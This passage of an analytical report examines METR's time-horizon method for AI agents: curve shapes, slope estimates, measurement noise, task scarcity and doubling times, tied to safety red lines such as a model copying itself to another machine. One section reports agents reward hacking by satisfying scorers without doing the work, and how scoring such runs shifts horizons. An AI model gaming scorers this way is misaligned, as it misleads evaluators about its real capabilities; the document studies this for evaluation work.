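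Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The three ratios in the table are larger, at 4.6, 5.5 and 10.3. Those horizons come from fitted logistic curves, which could favour the logistic in this comparison. METR also tried a local average, which assumes no formula for the curve. It put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 67 minutes (arithmetic), almost the same as the logistic value. The half-life model would put it at nearly four hours, given the 50% horizon of 12 hours.

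The *Weibull curve* relaxes Ord's assumption by letting the risk of failure change with task length:

p = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ the shape. With κ = 1 the risk of failure per minute is constant, and the curve is the same as Ord's. With κ below 1 that risk falls as tasks get longer, so success declines more gradually. Zhao reports that Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in 2026 and found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Also in 2026, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that the agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

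| Curve | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Width from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3.1 | 4.4 doublings |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 doublings |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 doublings |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 per doubling | 5.0 | 7.3 doublings |
| Logistic, β = 0.4 per doubling | 11.0 | 11.0 doublings |

(Arithmetic from the formulas.)

Even in the half-life model, the steepest of these, tasks must become 22 times longer for success to fall from 90% to 10%. The width of the transition depends on the model, but the decline is gradual in all of them.

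Most of the other curves METR tried address a weakness of the logistic curve on very short tasks, where it predicts near-certain success but real models occasionally fail. The fitting rule penalises a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times as much as a failure on a 50% task, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. One remedy is to impose a ceiling by multiplying every predicted rate by 0.995. Another is the *Cauchy curve*, p = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, where x takes the place of the logit. It reaches 80% at almost the same x as the logistic curve (1.38 against 1.39), but it doesn't reach 99% until x is 31.8, compared with 4.6 for the logistic. It therefore allows for rare failures on tasks far below the model's limit. METR also tried versions that minimise squared errors, which penalise such failures less, and several methods that smooth the data without a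 formula.

For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to how the curve is fitted, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon. METR found that the common-slope logistic predicted held-out data best, while the Weibull curve, the local average and most other versions of the logistic did about as well as one another. METR did not include the Cauchy curve in that group. The data therefore support a smooth, shallow decline much more firmly than they support the logistic formula.

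### Why the curve does not reveal how agents fail

Ord changed his mind because he read the curve as a record of what happens during a task. A Weibull κ below 1 would then mean that an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao objects that the curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one task through time. If an agent is better at some kinds of task than others, the average curve can flatten out even if the risk of failure is constant within each task.

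As an invented example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and both groups follow Ord's original model exactly. The average success rate is then 80% at 40 minutes and 50% at about three hours. The 50% horizon is 4.5 times the 80% horizon, compared with 3.1 times for either group alone. A logistic curve fitted to these two horizons has a β of 0.64 per doubling of task length, about what METR finds for real models.

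Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a β of at most 1 in natural logarithms, or 0.69 per doubling, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk of failure. Such a curve could also come from tasks whose risk rises as the agent works. β is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all three models in the first table. Ord had noted the possibility of such mixtures in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

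Zhao uses repeated runs to tell the explanations apart. Let p be an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length. If all those tasks were equally hard for the agent, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed would be p². If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, the chance would be p, because the second run would always repeat the result of the first. METR's data lie between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while independent runs with the predicted success rates would agree in about 60%. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, Zhao's estimates are evidence against a risk of failure that falls during a task, and so against Ord's later view. The estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in the newer release the answer depends on how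 METR obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that an answer requires experiments that vary the length of the same task.

This matters for a red line because the success curve averaged over many tasks can be shallow while the curve for a particular chain of steps, such as copying a model to a new machine, is steeper.

### Bends in the line and the end of the suite

All the curves so far assume that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI, wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the data to estimate how human time converts into difficulty, with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models and a common slope. Their fit predicted held-out data better than the straight line on all 12 of their scores. The conversion is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for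 the models. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This flat stretch can make gradual progress look like a jump. A small gain in capability can move a model's horizon in this region from 4 minutes to 15 because tasks of those lengths are almost equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian found that across this gap, success rates at every task length changed much less than one would expect from the jump in horizon. Most of their improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the stronger models of 2025 and 2026, a straight line through the longer tasks is still a reasonable approximation.

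METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts 37% success at that length (calculated from the fit), so the part of the curve below 37% is extrapolated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for this model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The fitted line may also not stay straight beyond the suite. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks of several days could be unusually similar in difficulty, or could become harder very quickly.

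METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix of diagnostics for the time-horizon method. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The slopes of 0.4 and 0.6 both come from the older suites, so they describe how success falls as tasks lengthen from seconds to hours of human work. Applying them to tasks that take weeks requires extrapolation.

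## Checking whether the fitted slope is real

METR's slopes of about 0.6 describe averages over many tasks, and an average can decline smoothly with task length even if success on each task is all or nothing. Suppose each task has a sharp threshold, below which models always fail and above which they always succeed, and that these thresholds follow human working time only loosely. One two-hour task might be solvable by a model with a 15-minute horizon, while another requires a 16-hour horizon. A model's success rate on two-hour tasks is the share of them whose thresholds it has passed. Longer tasks have higher thresholds on average, so this share falls gradually with length, and a logistic curve can fit it perfectly.

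The amount of scatter needed is easy to calculate. If the thresholds scatter around human time in a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of s doublings, the averaged curve is exactly logistic, with slope

β = π/(√3 × s) = 1.81/s

If two-hour tasks differ in difficulty and the model masters each one suddenly, a β of 0.6 requires s = 3.0 doublings, a factor of about 8. Roughly 72% of these tasks would then go from failure to success while the model's horizon grew from 15 minutes to 16 hours (calculated from β). The same curve can also appear if all two-hour tasks are equally hard and the model masters each one gradually. The slope alone therefore can't show whether success on a particular dangerous task would jump or rise gradually.

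### What repeated attempts show

Running each task repeatedly, as Zhao did to study how agents fail, can also show whether models master tasks gradually or suddenly. The table shows the results expected in each case from eight attempts at each task near a model's 50% horizon, next to METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of about that length.

| | Always succeeds | Mixed results | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
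| Every task at 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| Every task flips | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | about a third | about a third | about a third |

(The first row is arithmetic for eight attempts per task.)

These thirds allow an estimate of how steep the curve is for a single task. The estimate has to allow for luck, because eight successes in a row don't prove a success rate of 100%. If the tasks' true logits are normally distributed around zero, a third of tasks will show eight successes out of eight when the standard deviation is about 5.9 logits, or 5.1 if GPT-5 had only six attempts. GPT-5's averaged slope of 0.56 implies that task difficulty varies by a little over three doublings. Dividing the standard deviation in logits by this spread in doublings gives a single-task slope of 1.7 to 1.9, about three times the averaged one. Success on a typical task would rise from 10% to 90% over about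 2.5 doublings of a model's horizon, compared with nearly eight on the averaged curve.

The averaged slope mostly reflects uncertainty about when AI will master a task, because the task may be much easier or harder for AI than its length suggests. The single-task slope indicates how quickly success on one dangerous task would rise once it begins to. At 1.8 logits per doubling of the time horizon, success on that task would go from 10% to 40% after one doubling and to 80% after another. This is faster than METR's averaged curve implies, but developers could still see an intermediate score if they test models often enough.

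The estimate assumes that a longer horizon makes every task easier by the same amount. But part of the scatter may come from quirks of one AI model on one task. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate statistical model gives each task a difficulty that is shared by all AI models and depends on human time, the task's family and a random remainder. It also allows one AI model's runs on the same task to be correlated beyond what that difficulty explains. If such quirks are large, a new AI model could make no progress on a given task or master it at once, whatever the AI's horizon.

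METR's March note also tried a curve that allows for correlation between runs, but fixed it at only 0.1. At that value, all eight attempts would have the same outcome on about 5% of tasks near the horizon. We calculate that matching the two-thirds seen for GPT-5 would require a correlation of about 0.7.

In the same note, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always pass. The success rate stayed at 0% on one task, rose from 0% to 83% and 100% on two others, from 25% to 86% and 100% on two more, and from 50% to 100% on one. METR had put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its older suite, so the horizon grew by about 1.3 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With that growth, the averaged slope would take a 25% task to about 42%, and a single-task slope of 1.8 would take it to about 78% (calculated here). The results favour the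 steeper slope, but they probably exaggerate the typical step, because METR examined these tasks in response to Opus 4.6 doing unusually well on the public ones.

### Failures on easy tasks and a penalty on steep curves

The averaged slope also has problems, one of which is that failures on very short tasks flatten the logistic curve. To measure this effect, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The slope rose from 0.41 to about 0.65 per doubling (arithmetic). No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially under the same change. METR attributes the difference to Opus 4.6 being closest to the end of the suite, where there are few longer tasks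 to constrain the other end of the curve.

A mistake in the fitting procedure also made every curve slightly too flat. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program scored each curve by how well it matched the results, minus a penalty equal to the square of the slope. This common technique, called regularisation, pulls estimates towards zero.

Flattening a fitted curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers a weak model's, because the curve pivots around the task lengths where most of the tasks are. A strong model's success rate falls to 50% on tasks longer than these, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at an even longer task length. The reverse happens for a weak model, whose success rate falls to 50% on shorter tasks. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error had therefore also made progress between old and new models look faster than it was.

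### Errors in the human times

The human completion times used to fit every slope are also uncertain. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of the "true" length. Where it had to rely on an expert's estimate, the factor was 4.

Random errors in the recorded task lengths blur the curve. If a task recorded as four hours long really takes one, a model's success on it counts as success on a long task. The longest entries are especially likely to be overestimates, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to top the list. METR expects the noise to raise the strongest models' 50% horizons and to lower 80% horizons generally.

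METR tried to correct for noise in the task lengths using SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added extra noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve on 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level, and measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew. It then extended that trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the 80% horizon rose by 9%. This extrapolation is uncertain. Adding as much noise as METR believes is already present sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

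Errors in the human times explain only a small part of the scatter described above. I calculate from METR's noise figures that they make up about a quarter of the variance for tasks whose lengths were guessed, and about 7% for tasks with two successful timings. Most of the scatter must come from tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI.

ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applies to every task, the curve shifts sideways and keeps its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows with task length. For example, METR's stronger contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. If the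 tasks recorded at eight hours really took sixteen and the one-minute tasks were right, the true slope would be about 10% shallower (my calculation).

People also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis of METR's data, puts people's success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22% and finds that GPT-5 was more reliable than people on tasks up to 4.5 hours. Those two points and GPT-5's fitted curve give people a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length (calculated here). METR gives these human success rates little weight because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The rates still suggest that part of the decline with length comes from the tasks and the test conditions.

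According to the same analysis, AI slopes have been flattening towards the human one. The trend is weak and explains only about 30% of the variation between models, even within OpenAI's series. Stronger models are closer to the upper limit of the suite, where failures on easy tasks flatten the fit most, so their slopes could flatten without any change in how models fail.

### How few tasks decide the result

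Even in a suite of 228 tasks, few are near a given model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from 2025, pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the leading models' horizons moved through that year. Most tasks in that range came from cybersecurity contests and machine learning. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

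The post's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on the six tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts about 29% success on tasks in the middle of the two-to-four-hour range. If the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the chance of failing all six is 0.71⁶, or about 13%, so the zero is weak evidence against a logistic curve. Zero successes over dozens of attempts would be overwhelming evidence against it if each attempt were an independent draw.

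The same reasoning limits how much repeated runs improve the estimate. With 14 tasks and eight attempts at each, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if all 112 attempts are independent. If the attempts at each task either all succeed or all fail, the standard error is about 13 points, which at a slope of 0.58 shifts the horizon by nearly a full doubling (own calculation). More attempts at the same tasks would then barely reduce the error.

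A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied to the post that many curves fit the data about equally well and that horizons grow exponentially under all of them. The employee explained this growth by noting that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and that models' raw scores have risen at a steady rate. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper disagreed with some of the post's claims but listed the limited number and distribution of tasks among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

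Another commenter checked whether the relation between task length and success depended on the very short tasks. Average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length without them and by 7.2 with them. Excluding them reduced the variation explained by task length from 83% to 51%, but METR's side noted that a narrower range of lengths lowers this figure in any data set. These replies are convincing about the overall trend and the direction of the curve, but they don't make any one model's slope precise. METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

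A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the current suite is public, including all five of the long research tasks. Most models' 50% horizons change by 5–10% when METR drops the public tasks, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of those five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the drop to Opus 4.6 being especially good at optimisation problems, which these tasks are. If so, the scores are legitimate, but the 12-hour figure is not representative of other long tasks.

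The following table collects the alternatives for this one model.

| Opus 4.6, by method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.41 |
| Tasks under 15 minutes set to success | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 0.65 |
| Task lengths adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.53 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min | 0.45 |
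| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.58 |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.58 |

(Slopes are arithmetic, as are the 80% horizons marked "about" and the 50% horizon in the last row.)

Nearly every alternative gives a steeper curve than the standard fit, so a β of 0.41 is probably too low for this model. Even with a β of 0.65, success still takes almost seven doublings to fall from 90% to 10%. The known distortions change the horizon by a factor of two or more, but they don't turn the averaged curve into a step.

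The problem gets worse as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models pass almost everything in it. Results from a saturated suite cover only the top of the curve, so a few failures determine the slope. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* had the same difficulty with tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the analysis could place its 50% horizon only somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, a range of almost three doublings. It also warned that the S-shaped curve was becoming less suitable. METR is trying to restore the missing part of its own curve with the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026.

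### How to score a run in which the model cheated

An agent is reward hacking when it satisfies the scorer without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score.

How evaluators score cheating matters because a cheated run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 25% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 75% if they count as successes. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is 2.2 logits. If the same thing happened on every task, then at a slope of 0.58 logits per doubling, the estimated horizon would differ by almost four doublings,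 or about 14-fold.

In a more extreme, real case, METR's June 2026 time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The higher figure is an extrapolation, since it is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. With the shared slope, I calculate that the two horizons correspond to about 30% and 86% success on 30-hour tasks.

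Cheating can distort the slope as well as the horizon. If a model cheats mostly on long tasks that it can't complete honestly, counting those runs as successes raises its measured success rate on long tasks, so the rate seems to fall more gradually with task length than it really does. Discarding those runs has a similar effect, because successes then make up a larger share of the remaining runs on long tasks.

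### A checklist for reading a published slope

1. Convert the slope to logits per doubling. If the source gives only horizons, divide the 50% horizon by the 80% one. A ratio near 5 means a slope near 0.6, and a ratio above 10 is a reason to suspect failures on easy tasks.
2. Look for success rates on individual tasks. If most are close to 0% or 100%, the slope mainly measures differences between tasks, and success on any one of them will rise faster than the curve suggests.
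3. Count the tasks within two doublings of the horizon, and ignore the number of runs. With fewer than about 20 tasks, treat the horizon as uncertain by at least a factor of two.
4. Compare the horizon with the longest task. METR stops trusting its estimates at 16 hours, about half the length of its longest task.
5. Check whether someone has refitted the curve without the easiest tasks, without the public ones and with a slope shared by all models. Use the range of results in place of the single published value.
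6. Find out how many task lengths are guesses and whether the people who timed the long tasks were as skilled as those who timed the short ones.
7. Ask for the result with cheated runs counted as failures and again with them counted as successes. If the two differ by several doublings, neither supports a claim about how close the model is to a red line.

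## Converting the slope into months and model releases

A developer deciding when to strengthen its safeguards needs to know how long models will take to go from mostly failing a particular task to mostly succeeding at it. That time depends on the slope and on how fast the best models' time horizon grows.

### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
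|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | 4.0 months |

(The last column is arithmetic, with a work week counted as 40 hours.)

Lee gives the first four horizons, rounded from METR's estimates. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from a report by the news outlet The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The series mixes task suites, which matters for GPT-5, because METR's first suite had put that model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that the model completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, the longest that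 METR's older suite can reliably measure.

A doubling time calculated from two models is very uncertain. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time since GPT-5 of between about 1.3 and eight months (calculated for this report). Analysts therefore fit a trend line through many models. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends for models released from early 2019 to March 2025. The exponential, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the upper limit.

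Growth has since sped up. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses the January 2026 suite, put growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (a doubling every 7.6 months). The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

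Part of the long record still comes from the old suite, because METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January. It left out models that were no longer available, had been far from the frontier, or, like GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the program through which they use tools. The seven-month figure therefore describes a period that METR can't fully remeasure with its newer tasks.

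The pace may differ in other fields. AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimates a doubling time of about eight months, which it calls an upper bound, so growth may have been faster.

### METR's update of November 2026

Faisal reports that in the update Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, the horizon continues to double, now roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about four on the earlier version of the chart. Single estimates vary too much for this difference alone to show an acceleration. The new figure does agree with the doubling time of about 3.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, calculated from the table.

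A rule of thumb based on a different measure gives a similar pace. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on this index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, those rates work out to doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

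The models did badly on the tasks METR added to its suite that call for judgment. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

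The likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes progress on checkable tasks. Copying a model to another machine is checkable, because a test can confirm whether the copy is running. Automating AI research, which developers also treat as a threshold, depends partly on judgment, so the same doubling time could be badly wrong for it.

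### From doublings to months

On a task that stays the same, each doubling of the horizon adds β logits, so the transition width of 4.39/β doublings is also the distance the horizon has to grow. If each doubling takes D months, then

months from 10% to 90% = (4.39/β) × D

The two slopes of 0.4 and 0.6 per doubling span the range of most of METR's fitted curves. The last row uses 1.8, a rough estimate of the slope for a single typical task, based on how often repeated runs agree.

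| Slope β | Doublings needed | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.0 | 77 months | 44 months | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 51 months | 29 months | 26 months |
| 1.8 (single task) | 2.4 | 17 months | 10 months | 9 months |

(Arithmetic.)

Under the averaged slopes, the average success rate on many tasks of one fixed length would take at least about 26 months to rise from 10% to 90%. A single task can make the same rise in well under a year. An evaluator who tests twenty different tasks related to a red line should therefore expect the average to climb over two years or more, with individual tasks going from failure to success at different times within that period.

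The formula also shows how much warning very low scores give. A rise in success from 1% to 10% is 2.4 logits, which works out to about 14 months at a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. With ten attempts per task, an evaluator would see mostly zeros during that time. On a single task with a slope of 1.8, the same rise takes less than five months.

The formula assumes that newer models' curves have the same slope, which METR's data broadly support, and that the doubling time stays constant throughout the transition.

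### Checking the formula against fixed tasks

AISI's results on hour-long software tasks, from late 2023 to mid-2025, allow a check that doesn't use METR's curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures the company's own agents on real research assignments over a later period.

| Tasks | Change in success | Months | Logits gained | Logits per month | Months for 10% to 90% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
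| AISI, software, an hour or more | under 5% to over 40% | about 19 | at least 2.5 | at least 0.13 | at most 33 |
| AISI, apprentice-level cybersecurity | just over 10% to 50% | about 20 | about 2.2 | 0.11 | 40 |
| OpenAI, research, 2–4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 29 |
| OpenAI, research, 4–8 hours | 13% to 35% | 7 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 24 |

(The last four columns are arithmetic. The dates "late 2023" and "early 2024" leave the AISI periods uncertain by a month or two.)

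All four rates imply a transition lasting two to three and a half years. For comparison, a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling predicts a rise of 0.17 logits per month if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 0.09 if it is seven months.

Success rates on AISI's software tasks rose a little faster than the formula predicts. With Greenblatt's doubling times for 2024 and 2025, the horizon should have doubled about 3.5 times between late 2023 and mid-2025. At 0.6 logits per doubling, that is a rise of 2.1 logits, while AISI's scores rose by at least 2.5. If the starting rate were 2% instead of 5%, the rise would be 3.5 logits. AISI's tasks may be more alike than METR's, which would make the averaged curve steeper. AISI also plots the best score so far, which keeps lucky results, and relies on experts' estimates of task length. None of these differences is large enough to turn the rise into a jump,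 but AISI groups the tasks into broad bands, and its published figures don't show how success on any single task changed.

OpenAI's rates come closer to the prediction, partly by luck. The company estimated how long each assignment would take a person and, according to iXBT, warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they handed over harder work, the true gain is larger than the table shows. If they learned which jobs suit an agent, it is smaller. Success also depends on the kind of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 25% of those to write code for running models. That gap is 2.4 logits, or about 14 months of progress at 0.17 logits per month (arithmetic).

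Success rates rose more on OpenAI's longer tasks than on its shorter ones, so the curve of success against task length flattened. A straight line through the two bands puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The same method puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, almost no change, though this calculation extrapolates a long way from two points. The estimated timing of a transition in OpenAI's data therefore depends heavily on whether it runs from usually failing to sometimes succeeding, or from sometimes succeeding to nearly always succeeding.

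METR's 80% estimates have moved just as unevenly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models, although its 50% horizon was the highest METR had recorded. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes on the same suite. METR says its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends over the long run, but over a few months one can double while the other barely changes.

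### What one release adds

People outside a company see its models' capabilities grow only when it releases a new one, and each release adds several months of progress at once. If a new model's horizon is two doublings longer than its predecessor's, a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling raises its success rate on every task by 1.2 logits. A success rate of 10% rises to 27%, and one of 50% rises to 77%.

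Two doublings is a large gain for one release, though not an unusual one for a company that updates its models twice a year. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, after only two months. The size of a typical step depends on how long the interval is:

| Time since the last tested model | Doublings gained | 10% on an average task becomes | 10% on a single task becomes |
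|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.6 | 13% | 23% |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 23% | 69% |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 45% | 98% |

(Arithmetic with a doubling time of 3.6 months and slopes of 0.6 and 1.8.)

The underlying progress is the same in every row. Evaluators who test every two months can follow the slope, but with yearly tests a single task appears to jump from failure to near-certain success. A company that delays a release for safety reasons but keeps training also makes the next publicly visible increase bigger. The company can avoid surprise by testing its internal models during development, but outsiders can't test those models.

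Gaps in testing make the steps between scores even larger. METR does not evaluate every release, and in the spring of 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon. Once it has access to a model, METR needs at least one to two weeks of work to estimate its horizon, and it publishes horizons only for public models. Evaluators who find a large rise between two scores should first check how many models the developer built in between.

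Success rates can also rise between releases, because developers keep improving the harness around a model. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic one. Historically, the newest model with a basic harness had scored below the previous generation's best agent. A model that scores 10% on its release day may therefore score higher a few months later with a better harness.

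### Is the pace itself rising?

The calculations so far use a fixed doubling time. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the doubling time will shrink, and transitions that now take two years will take less. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

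METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

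The result surprised some forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the study, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Public data alone show a smaller speed-up. Anthropic had calculated 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company hadn't yet released.

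Most readers can't check the evidence behind the estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

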